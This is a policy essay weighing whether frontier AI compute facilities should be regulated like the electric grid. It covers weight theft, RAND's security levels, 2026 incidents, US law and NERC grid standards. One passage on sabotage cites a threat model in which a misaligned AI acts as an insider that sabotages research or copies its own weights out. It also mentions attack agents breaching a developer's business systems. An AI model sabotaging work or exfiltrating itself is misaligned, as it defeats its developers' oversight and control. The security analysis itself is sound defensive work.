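# Should frontier compute facilities be regulated as critical infrastructure?

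## What these facilities hold, who threatens them, and what "critical infrastructure" means in law

A frontier compute facility is a data center where a company trains or runs the most capable artificial intelligence models. It holds costly chips and the models themselves, which makes it a target for theft, and it draws enough power to disturb the electric grid around it. In the United States, the owners largely decide how well to guard it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), the Trump administration had given no sign by April 2026 that it wanted security requirements specific to data centers. By contrast, federal regulators impose security rules on power companies and nuclear plants, check compliance and can punish violations. Governments count both as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would gravely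 harm security, the economy or public health. Whether frontier compute facilities belong under similar rules depends on what they hold, who threatens them, and how much legal force the label "critical infrastructure" has.

### Training clusters and the copies they produce

Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, divides AI data centers into training centers, which turn large amounts of data into a model, and inference centers, which run the finished model for users. Both need processors, storage, networking, power and cooling, like any data center, but their processors do many calculations in parallel and so use more electricity and give off more heat. Companies now build training centers in remote parts of states such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, near power plants. Inference centers can be built closer to cities to reduce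 delay for users.

The core of a training center is the training cluster, thousands of AI chips on a fast internal network, all working on one model. The model consists of its weights, which are learned numbers, and each chip holds a share of the weights or processes a share of the data. For each batch of data, the chips calculate how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, exchange those corrections over the network and update the weights. Since the chips depend on one another at every step, one failure can stop the whole run. The software therefore periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which an interrupted run can resume. A long run leaves many checkpoints, and the last few are worth nearly as much as the finished model.

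After training, a model's weights are copied to more places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from the policy research organization RAND, identifies five environments in which developers have to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service that answers customers, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organization runs the model itself. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart reported that researchers sometimes kept weights on their laptops too. RAND treats less secure extra copies as a separate attack path, since a thief who finds one can ignore the defenses around all the others. This is a problem for any rule that applies to individual buildings, because securing a rural training cluster does not protect copies of the same weights in a rented data hall near a city.

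Model weights are harder to steal because they are large. In 2024, RAND put frontier models at terabytes and expected them to grow. Copying one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about three months at one megabit per second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques behind a model sit in code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give them away. Rules for data centers can therefore protect weights much better than they can protect techniques.

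### Four harms

Theft gets the most attention of any harm, for good reason. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal it. Thiergart adds that the thief can strip out the safety training. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) extends the argument to rivalry between states, where one theft could erase years of technological lead. The victim keeps the original, may not notice the theft, and cannot recover the copy.

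An attacker can sabotage a training run without copying anything, by altering the data, code, hardware or weights. The developer then spends months producing a model that is worse than it should be or contains a hidden flaw. Thiergart is most worried about covert sabotage at the point when AI systems do much of AI research, because a leading developer that loses a few weeks then might never recover its position. Guards at the gate don't help against these attacks, and the defenses that could help are immature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the strongest states, acknowledges that reliable detection of malicious training data is still an open research problem. It also counts a misaligned AI model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out.

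A bomb, a fire, a power cut or a hacked cooling system can also shut down the facility itself. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people overlook the simpler systems around the servers, such as cooling, fire suppression and door controls. He said an attacker who took over these systems could shut down all the computers. A checkpoint stored elsewhere preserves the model, but the developer still needs another cluster of the same size to continue training.

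Backup copies and spare sites protect against loss, but they can make theft easier by giving a thief more places to look. RAND's strictest benchmark puts secrecy first. Under it, operators would refuse to plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault. Grid rules have the opposite priority because their purpose is to keep electricity flowing. A regulator who applied them unchanged to model weights would wrongly put availability ahead of secrecy.

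In the fourth case, the facility itself harms the grid. Thousands of chips that pause and resume in step can make a site's electricity demand jump within seconds. When the voltage on the line dips, protective equipment may switch the entire site to backup power, suddenly leaving the grid with more generation than it can use. Both problems can occur without an attacker, and the remedy lies in electrical engineering and the terms of the site's grid connection.

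### RAND's five security levels

The field has settled on RAND's five security levels (SLs) as its common standard for protecting model weights from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 methods of attack, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each level is the protection a system needs against one of those classes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

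| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money and much more access |
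| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the backing of a state |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definitions get more cautious at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters most for policy at present. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, so a facility at SL3 is exposed to the routine operations of a foreign intelligence service.

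RAND listed benchmark measures for each level. At SL2, weights stay on servers and off local devices. At SL3, staff can access them only through software that makes copying hard, and an insider-threat program is in place to detect misuse. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network except in production use, and they are protected by eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

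Leading developers publish little that would let outsiders check which security level they have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4 and a few were far behind. That month, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put its "ASL-3" protections into effect against what it calls "sophisticated non-state attackers," including two-party authorization and limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic's statement of scope, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers state-sponsored programs only where they use broad, untargeted techniques. The company expects to need protection against state-level theft later.

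A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, places the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as a rule that only approved programs may run, though Anthropic enforces its bandwidth limits in the network and SL4 would require enforcing them in hardware. The essay also lists lapses that seem inconsistent with a high rating. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic released the model to selected organizations. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights, but SL3 should prevent unauthorized access through a contractor's account.

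The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also found that some developers had made no public security commitments. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases, outside recipients leaked a copy the company had given them. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights, because most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them and many never become public, according to RAND.

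The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit cross-industry group behind the draft SL5 standard, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its first draft concentrates on construction, hardware and staffing, because operators cannot add these at short notice. A regulator would face the same problem. A mandate will cost much more to meet if it arrives after a facility is built, and companies are building many facilities now.

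### Three events of 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, and it warned of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region. These zones are groups of data centers that cloud companies keep apart so that one can fail without the others. This separation works well against fires and blown transformers but less well against an enemy who attacks several targets on the same day.

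Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banks and payment services suffered outages. Amazon lost buildings and power, and the services that failed were general cloud products such as storage and databases. There were no reports of stolen model weights. Security rules for operators could not have prevented much of the damage. Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data center can do very little about a bomb from a fighter jet.

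The second event was an intrusion into business software. In October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents came in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but denied that the agents had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The two companies still disagree about how serious the exposure was and whether Cathedral followed the rules for outside testers.

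Also in October, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. In November, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

Nobody is known to have lost weights in any of the three incidents. Only the drone strikes affected data centers, and those sites were not known to be training clusters. The other two incidents took place in office software and in a meeting room, where a rule covering only data centers would not have applied. They fit the warning from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that conversations and ordinary staff access are among the easiest ways for research secrets to leak. They are poor evidence of how well Anthropic or OpenAI guards its weights, since neither incident is known to have tested those defenses.

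### What designation does in American law

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government sorts these into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads eight sectors, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

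According to the same article, designation brings incident response, cybersecurity software, access to federal monitoring systems and tailored threat intelligence, often free of charge. It also gives a sector priority when agencies divide limited staff and money. ANCHOR-CI, a program the Department of Homeland Security started in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. A frontier developer could therefore gain the status without the new AI sector that one advocacy group has proposed.

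Critical infrastructure status does not itself impose security duties. A separate statute must give an agency the power to write and enforce rules, and that agency is often not the one that leads the sector. CISA leads the nuclear sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the power to require armed guards at nuclear plants under the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy leads the energy sector, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the grid's mandatory reliability standards under a 2005 law.

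Lee reads NSM-22, a 2024 presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure, as having designated data centers a critical part of it, but finds no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for AI data centers. Some federal law applies to them indirectly. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers and investors, lists foreign-investment review, data-security rules and export controls. None of these is a general security standard for the facility. Debates over whether AI "is" critical infrastructure are therefore often about access to federal services. The harder question is whether Congress should give a regulator power over these companies and what that regulator should require.

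Even binding rules may not protect these facilities from foreign states. RAND cited the US intelligence community's 2023 judgment that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of critical infrastructure, and inferred that existing requirements and resources do not reliably keep states out. If so, regulation could bring every frontier facility up to the current standard of American infrastructure and still leave model weights exposed to the attackers who want them most.

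### Two kinds of rule

A lawmaker who wanted to create duties could write them as prescriptive or performance-based rules. A prescriptive rule specifies the measures an operator must take, such as keeping model weights off laptops or having two people approve every access. A performance-based rule sets the required result and leaves the means to the operator. For example, it might require security that would stop ten professional criminals with several months and $1 million from copying the weights.

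RAND's scale borrows from both. RAND defines each level by the attacker and lists measures in the benchmark, but insists that the lists are not a compliance regime. In its view, an organization can follow every instruction in a very flexible framework and still be insecure, while a security team working through a very prescriptive one may neglect the weaknesses particular to its own systems.

The choice also determines what an inspector can check. Anyone can quickly confirm that a door needs two keys. Confirming that security measures achieve the required result takes a simulated attack, like the mock assaults nuclear regulators run on power plants. A test team can imitate ten criminals at a reasonable cost, but no regulator will spend a billion dollars and several years imitating the SL5 attacker, so at that level even a performance-based rule has to rely on lists of measures and expert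 judgment.

Existing security regimes combine the two approaches in different proportions. How much of each would carry over to training clusters depends on whom the regime covers, whether an owner could escape it by moving the weights to another site, and whether it is designed to stop a vandal, a disloyal employee or a foreign state. It also depends on what the operator must do, whether inspectors test the site by attacking it or only read its paperwork, how large the penalties are relative to the cost of compliance, and who pays that cost. Where protection has failed, it matters whether the operator had broken the rules or followed them.

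## Cybersecurity standards for the electric grid

Power companies in the United States have had to meet federal cybersecurity standards since 2008. They own their equipment and choose most of their security tools. That makes the grid a natural first comparison for frontier compute facilities, where private owners also run computers whose failure could hurt people outside the company.

### Who writes the rules

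Grid reliability standards used to be voluntary. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, adopted a voluntary cybersecurity standard in 2003. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, traces the present rules to that standard. In August 2003, a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and into Ontario. Everyday failures, including power lines that sagged into trees and an alarm system that had stopped working without the operators' knowledge, caused it, not an attack. Neglect at one company had cut off power to its neighbors, and American and Canadian investigators recommended making the standards mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

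Grid cybersecurity entered federal law as part of reliability. The Federal Power Act's definition of a reliability standard, quoted in a February notice from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026), includes "cybersecurity protection" but excludes any requirement to enlarge facilities or build new power plants or lines. Regulators can therefore use these standards to make a company secure a substation, but not to make it build a spare one.

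The Act divides the work between NERC and FERC. NERC drafts a standard with engineers from the industry, the companies vote on it, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a problem, but it leaves the wording to NERC. An approved standard binds the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, and either body can enforce it. FERC approved the first eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in January 2008, in Order No. 706. The last major revision came in 2013. There are now 14 standards, including CIP-014, which covers physical attacks on key substations.

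The vote gives companies a large say in their own rules. A good argument for it is that a badly designed security measure can cause an outage, and the people who run the equipment are likely to notice the flaw first. The vote also works partly because the industry is big. FERC's counts of the American companies subject to the standards range from about 1,500 to about 1,700. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so if they voted on their own security standards, two or three could block anything expensive.

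### Following one substation through the standards

The CIP standards are based on the damage a computer system could cause if it failed or were misused. They have no equivalent of RAND's security levels, which are based on an attacker's skill and budget.

The first step is to decide which devices the standards cover. The standards apply to the "bulk electric system," which generally means transmission equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more and generators connected at that voltage. It excludes local distribution. Within the system, a device is covered if its loss or misuse could, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. This applies even if the device has a backup, which is sensible because an attacker who can disable one device can often disable an identical spare.

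The owner then groups these devices into systems and ranks each as high, medium or low impact under standard CIP-002. High-impact systems include those at large control centers. Systems at smaller control centers, the highest-voltage transmission facilities, and large substations and power plants are medium impact. All others are low impact. ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2026), a briefing from one of the six regional bodies that work with NERC, reminded companies to reassess these rankings regularly and report changes.

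At a large substation where several transmission lines meet, for example, the control system includes relays, which open circuit breakers when they detect a fault, and a terminal that sends readings to a control center and receives commands. Technicians can also log in remotely. Anyone who misused the relays could disconnect the lines in seconds, so the relays meet the 15-minute test. The size of the substation makes the control system medium impact.

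The company must now put someone in charge of the system's security. Technicians must undergo a personnel risk assessment and security training before they get access. The control system sits behind an "electronic security perimeter," and the company has to manage every connection across it. A technician logging in from outside needs multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. A separate physical security plan sets out who can enter the building that houses the equipment.

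If the relay manufacturer then discovers a flaw and issues a patch, the company needs a process for evaluating and installing it. The company must also record the change so that unauthorized changes stand out, and protect the substation's network diagrams and other sensitive information. Before buying replacement relays, it must consider the risks the supplier poses. If an intruder gets in, the company follows a response plan and reports qualifying incidents to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes warnings around the industry. A recovery plan covers restoring the system. The newest standard, CIP-015, adds monitoring inside the network to detect intruders who may have passed the perimeter.

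Even this substation is vulnerable on the line to its control center. The standard on protecting communications covers only traffic between control centers. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a January review of whether the standards still match the threats, explains that substations often send data over circuits leased from telephone companies, using old protocols with no built-in encryption. By then, Salt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign, had compromised major telecommunications networks. NERC says most of the substation traffic could tolerate the small delay that encryption adds, but it is uncertain how many utilities encrypt it.

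A smaller substation with the same relays and software can have a control system classed as low impact, and most of the duties above do not apply to it. In a March order, FERC (2026) noted that most systems fall into this category and approved a stronger standard for them, CIP-003-11. But according to NERC's roadmap, multi-factor authentication is still only suggested for low-impact systems, and many basic practices remain optional even under the new standard. For example, a utility may not have to keep a full list of what is connected to its network.

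The 15-minute test is also a poor fit for model weights, because an intruder can copy them from a server without ever disrupting operations. The CIP standards do protect some information, but only because a thief could use it to disrupt the grid later.

### Audits, fines and secrecy

NERC and its regional bodies check compliance through audits, spot checks, and companies' self-certifications and self-reported violations. In its March order on new standards for virtual machines, FERC (2026) explained that auditors rely on a company's documentation to decide whether it has complied. They might ask for the training record of everyone with access to a substation or the log of every patch. Such records can establish that the company did the required work, but not that a skilled attacker would fail.

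FERC can impose penalties of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). Actual penalties have been far lower. The best-known case is a $10 million settlement that NERC filed in January 2019, which covered 127 violations between 2015 and 2018 and averaged about $79,000 per violation. At the 2026 ceiling, the maximum penalty for 127 violations lasting one day each would be about $201 million.

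NERC did not name the company. Sobczak and Behr (2019), in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, identified it as Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities, citing several industry sources. The Wall Street Journal also identified Duke. A Duke spokesman declined to comment.

The violations included poor patching and careless handling of laptops and other portable devices that connected to critical equipment. None caused an outage. NERC blamed weak involvement by management, confusion between departments, and a split between compliance and security staff. According to SecurityWeek, 13 of the violations were "serious" and most of the rest were moderate or medium. In the settlement, the company agreed to run yearly drills and create a central department to oversee CIP compliance.

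CIO Dive reported that the company had disclosed most of the violations. This is partly encouraging, because inspectors would have had trouble finding 127 separate lapses on their own. It may also help explain the modest fine, because a regulator that relies on companies to report their own violations can't impose the maximum penalty for every one. But a company can report only what it notices. In the case that set the previous record, a $2.7 million penalty in 2018, Pacific Gas & Electric left sensitive grid schematics exposed on the public internet for ten weeks. The utility learned of the exposure from a well-meaning hacker, as Sobczak and Behr's sources confirmed.

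Duke's anonymity started a dispute about how much the public should know. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty* that disclosure was necessary to hold the company accountable and to keep its customers from paying for its mistakes. In August 2019, FERC (2019) let the penalty stand and refused to let Public Citizen and others intervene, since the company had not asked for a review. Commissioner Richard Glick agreed with the decision but wanted more openness, because he thought managers who feared public embarrassment would take the standards more seriously. That week, the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed naming future violators while withholding technical details that could help an attacker.

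The staffs reversed course in 2020, after coming to agree with utility trade groups that disclosure could help malicious actors. Utility Dive reported that the staffs would now treat filings about CIP violations as confidential and that NERC would stop posting even redacted versions.

A notice that a utility has failed to patch its control systems is useful to anyone planning to break in, but the argument for secrecy is much weaker once the utility has fixed the problem. Delaying publication would address most of the concern. Full secrecy prevents outsiders from evaluating the regime. The redacted filing on the 127 violations ran to 765 pages and let reporters explain what had gone wrong and why. Today independent researchers have no comparable record for any company. They can't tell from NERC's overall totals whether the same utilities keep failing, or whether the fines change anyone's behavior.

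### What compliance costs

FERC has to estimate the paperwork its rules create. In its February notice, it estimated that paperwork for the CIP standards takes 833,369 hours and costs $64.4 million a year. In a June notice, FERC (2026) lowered the estimate to 683,088 hours and $52.8 million.

The February and June totals measure different things, so the drop between them is not a reliable guide to the trend in workload. February's estimate had a separate entry of 384,635 hours for 1,579 companies under CIP-003, the standard that contains the low-impact duties. The June table has no such entry, but it includes 230,800 hours of one-time work on the new standards for virtual machines, which the February total left out.

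February's averages are more useful for a single company. A utility that falls under all the main entries would spend about 1,300 hours a year on CIP paperwork, costing about $100,000. FERC assumes that only around 400 companies have the heavier duties. For low-impact systems, it expects each small company to spend about $19,000 to implement CIP-003-11 and another $14,938 on paperwork over three years.

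These paperwork estimates are tiny compared with the cost of running a large utility. They leave out most of the cost of security, including firewalls, monitoring software, locked buildings and staff who respond to intrusions. Someone designing rules for training clusters couldn't use them to predict what the security itself would cost.

Electricity customers pay much of the cost of meeting security standards. A regulated utility can normally ask its regulator to let it recover reasonable security spending through electricity rates, while a power producer that sells at market prices has no assurance of recovering its costs. Recovery through rates makes utilities more willing to accept new standards, but it also gives them less reason to look for cheaper ways to meet them. Public Citizen's complaint about the anonymous settlement concerned the fine rather than ordinary compliance costs. A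 state regulator will find it harder to keep a fine out of customers' bills if nobody will confirm which company paid it. AI developers have no regulated rates, so they would have to cover the cost of new rules with money from their customers, their investors or the government.

### Most of the equipment gets the lighter rules

In 2019, attackers exploited a known flaw in the firewalls of a renewable energy operator. The firewalls kept restarting, and each time the operator briefly lost contact with some of its generating sites. The attack did not cause a power outage. The affected systems were rated low impact, a category with much lighter requirements than the strictest ones.

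The second case involved Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. It spent months inside the network of the municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, before the FBI alerted the utility. The utility serves a small town and mainly distributes power to local customers, an activity the federal standards exclude. Even a utility that seems too minor to regulate may give a foreign state a place to practice, or to collect information about how American utilities work.

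NERC's January roadmap suggests that these were not exceptions. NERC staff, the regional bodies and industry experts listed 34 security risks and surveyed the industry about them. They then assessed the 22 that seemed most important, looking at the likelihood and impact of each and the strength of existing defenses. They concluded that most of the technology that runs the grid now lies outside the medium- and high-impact categories. The share with the stronger protection is smaller than it was a decade ago and is still falling.

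The impact categories have stayed much the same as the grid has changed. A coal plant that closes may have had a medium-impact control system, but the solar farms, wind farms and batteries that replace it are often small enough that each counts as low impact. Many allow remote access, sometimes by a manufacturer or maintenance company that isn't registered with NERC and has no duties under the standards. The American Public Power Association, a trade group for community-owned utilities, quoted NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim as calling this growing portion of the equipment a security risk.

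The roadmap's finding concerns how much equipment falls into each category. By design, losing one low-impact site does little harm to the grid. The danger comes from losing many at once, for example through a flaw in software that hundreds of solar farms share. NERC and FERC have both warned about such coordinated attacks. A size threshold is easy to administer, but it can miss a threat that spreads across many small sites. A threshold based on the size of a training cluster would likewise miss copies of the trained model's weights held elsewhere.

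NERC admits that the roadmap's scores are rough. Its team often had no objective data on how well companies had implemented their defenses, and it recommends reading the scores as high, medium or low rather than as exact rankings. The industry survey ranked the priorities similarly, which is some reassurance, but the respondents work under the same standards and may overlook the same risks.

NERC's first proposal is to require multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems. Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas, listed this among the near-term changes in July and said an industry team led by NERC would start the process. NERC also wants to protect data that crosses public telephone networks. These are basic protections, not specialized defenses against a top intelligence agency, and many people already use multi-factor authentication for their email.

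### Paperwork, cloud computing and delay

Utilities have long complained that the standards reward good records more than good security. Part of the disagreement is about how prescriptive the rules are. FERC calls them results-based and says companies can choose how to comply, while Morgan Lewis describes the existing model as prescriptive and tied to particular assets. Both descriptions are partly right, because a standard may leave the choice of technology open, but a company still has to show an auditor what it did for each covered device.

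The standards are a poor fit for some old and simple equipment, such as satellite clocks and door control panels that can't perform the required security functions. Since Order No. 706, a company with such equipment has had to apply for a "technical feasibility exception," describe an alternative protection and explain how it will eventually stop needing the exception. According to the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, a company that installs another door panel of the same type has to seek approval again, even if the protection stays the same.

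The older CIP standards are also difficult to apply to virtual machines because they use terms that fit physical devices with fixed configurations. A virtual machine is software that does the job of a physical computer. Several can share the same hardware and move between servers, which can make systems easier to isolate and restore. FERC opened an inquiry into virtualization and cloud computing in 2020. NERC filed revised standards in July 2024, and FERC approved them in March 2026 in Order No. 919. They become mandatory in mid-2028, although companies can adopt them earlier on set dates.

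The new standards also replace the old exceptions with a rule that lets a company decide for itself that a system can't meet a requirement, as long as it documents the reason. NERC argued that this would cut administrative work and said it didn't expect many more exceptions. FERC agreed to drop the approval step, but under NERC's plan, regulators would have learned how many exceptions companies were using only through audits. FERC therefore ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make companies report each exception and the alternative protection, and submit the totals to FERC in an anonymized annual report.

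Flexible rules may not eliminate paperwork, because when companies can choose their own protections, the regulator needs some way to know what they chose. This reform doesn't require companies to use virtual machines, but FERC still expects about 400 companies to spend roughly $49,000 each on updating their documents.

Cloud computing is harder to accommodate because the utility doesn't own the machines. Under the existing standards, Morgan Lewis explains, companies are expected to control the hardware that runs critical systems. A cloud provider may protect that hardware very well, but the utility can't easily show an auditor around the provider's data center. NERC acknowledges in its roadmap that cloud services can improve monitoring and speed up recovery, so rules that keep utilities from using them could make the grid less secure.

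NERC has proposed a parallel set of "100-series" standards. For each system, a company could follow either the existing standards or the new ones. The new standards would define security goals, such as limiting access to people who need it, and let the company write its own plan for reaching them. A separate cloud standard would divide responsibilities between the utility and its cloud provider. Stakeholders have mostly welcomed the idea but want to see the text of the standards. Morgan Lewis expects some companies to end up running two compliance programs at once, and it warns that goals are harder to audit than a list of requirements. The utility would also depend on its cloud provider for evidence of compliance, so its contract would need to guarantee access to logs and cooperation with audits.

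The same issue would arise for any AI developer that trains or serves its models in rented data centers. A rule would need to bind both the developer, who decides who can access the model weights, and the building's owner, who could otherwise refuse an inspection.

NERC hopes to complete the cloud project by the end of 2027, but its record suggests that the new duties would take effect well after that. FERC approved the stronger low-impact standard three and a half years after the October 2022 review that prompted it. The American Public Power Association has reported that a NERC task force is looking for ways to improve how NERC develops standards.

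Drafting rules slowly has some value when a mistake could shut off power, but attackers are improving much faster than the rules. The think tank IFP (2026), which wants stronger security for AI data centers, estimates that AI's offensive cyber capabilities double about every five months. If that pace held, those capabilities would double more than nine times between when NERC filed its virtualization standards and when companies had to follow them.

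## The physical security rule that followed the Metcalf substation attack

NERC can write a standard quickly when it has to. A shooting at a single site in California prompted CIP-014, the standard on physical attacks against key substations, which NERC drafted in 11 weeks in 2014.

### The attack and the order

Early on April 16, 2013, someone fired a rifle at Pacific Gas & Electric's Metcalf substation in San Jose from outside its fence. The substation helps supply Silicon Valley. *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security* (Fugere, 2014), a presentation by an engineer at the state's utility regulator, lists damage to 17 transformers and six circuit breakers and a leak of 52,000 gallons of oil. The regulator (CPUC, 2013) put the damage at $15.4 million and recorded no injuries.

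No customers lost power, because the utility rerouted electricity around the site. The fence alarm went off at 1:37 a.m. on a spring night, when demand is usually low, so the lack of outages is weak evidence about what would happen if the same station failed on a hot afternoon.

Nobody has been charged in the attack. Utility Dive reported that a $250,000 reward had led to no arrests and that the FBI thought a disgruntled former employee was the most likely culprit. Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired FERC at the time, called the attack "the most significant incident of domestic terrorism" against the grid. He went public because there had been no arrests, according to News & Review's *Sabotage incident reported*, and the Wall Street Journal ran the story in February 2014.

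On March 7, FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days. That was almost 11 months after the shooting but only about a month after the Journal's story. A commentator in LexBlog's *FERC orders reliability standards for physical security of the grid* (2014) wondered whether the "media frenzy" had prompted the order. The timing is consistent with that, although FERC may have been preparing to act anyway. NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods and filed a draft on May 23. FERC approved it that November, and owners had until October 2015 to finish their first risk assessments.

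### What CIP-014 requires

The standard applies to companies with transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or more, and to some with substations between 200 and 499 kilovolts. FERC's order approving the first version, *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), sets out the steps these companies must take.

The owner first studies what would happen if it lost each of these stations. A station is critical if its loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures within an interconnection, a large network whose generators all run in step. This means the grid could swing out of control, break into pieces, or lose one line after another as each failure overloads the next. A station is not critical if its loss would only black out the surrounding county.

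An expert with no ties to the owner then checks the list. The owner must accept the expert's corrections or record a technical reason for rejecting them. If another company runs the control center for a critical station, the owner must notify that company, because the control center needs protection too.

Next, the owner evaluates how someone might attack each critical site and writes a security plan. The owner has 120 days to write the plan, but the work it calls for can take longer. A second outside review covers the threat evaluation and the plan, and the owner can again reject the advice if it documents why.

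CIP-014 sets no minimum level of protection. It doesn't require walls or cameras, or the armed guards that nuclear plants must have. It also doesn't define a standard attacker, so each owner decides what to prepare for. The standard is hard to call prescriptive or performance-based because it regulates how a company plans its security but lets the company decide how much is enough. An auditor can establish that the plan exists, that an outsider reviewed it and that the owner is carrying it out, but has no fixed benchmark for judging whether it would stop an attack.

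FERC had wanted government authorities to be able to add stations to an owner's list or remove them. It dropped the idea in the final order, reasoning that targeted audits would deal with bad lists. The owner therefore pays the reviewer who serves as the main check on its judgment.

To estimate the rule's paperwork burden, FERC assumed that 30 of the 357 registered transmission owners, about 8 percent, would have critical stations. Owners keep their lists of these stations confidential for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many stations the rule protects.

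FERC estimated that the rule's paperwork would cost the whole industry $3.4 million over three years. It estimated that an owner with no critical stations would spend about $3,600 in the first year, and one that had to complete every step would spend about $47,000. Utility trade associations replied that one medium-sized company expected to pay contractors about $270,000 for the studies, the verification and help with the plan. None of these figures includes construction costs.

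Construction costs far more. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, told FERC that cameras alone could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Robb (2023), in *Item A-3*, also said utilities had reported spending $10 million to $15 million on substation security, but didn't specify whether that was per site. Pacific Gas & Electric committed $100 million over three years to its critical facilities, including a wall around Metcalf. Utility Dive reported that someone later cut through Metcalf's fence and stole construction tools.

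### Moore County

On December 3, 2022, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and five undamaged substations also had to shut down. More than 45,000 customers lost power at the peak, according to WFDD's *Power restored to North Carolina county affected by shooting* (2022), though Robb later put the number at about 42,000. Duke finished repairs four days after the attack. George (2025) reported in *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later* that an 87-year-old woman died after the outage cut power to her oxygen equipment. When the article appeared, the police had no new leads, despite a $100,000 reward.

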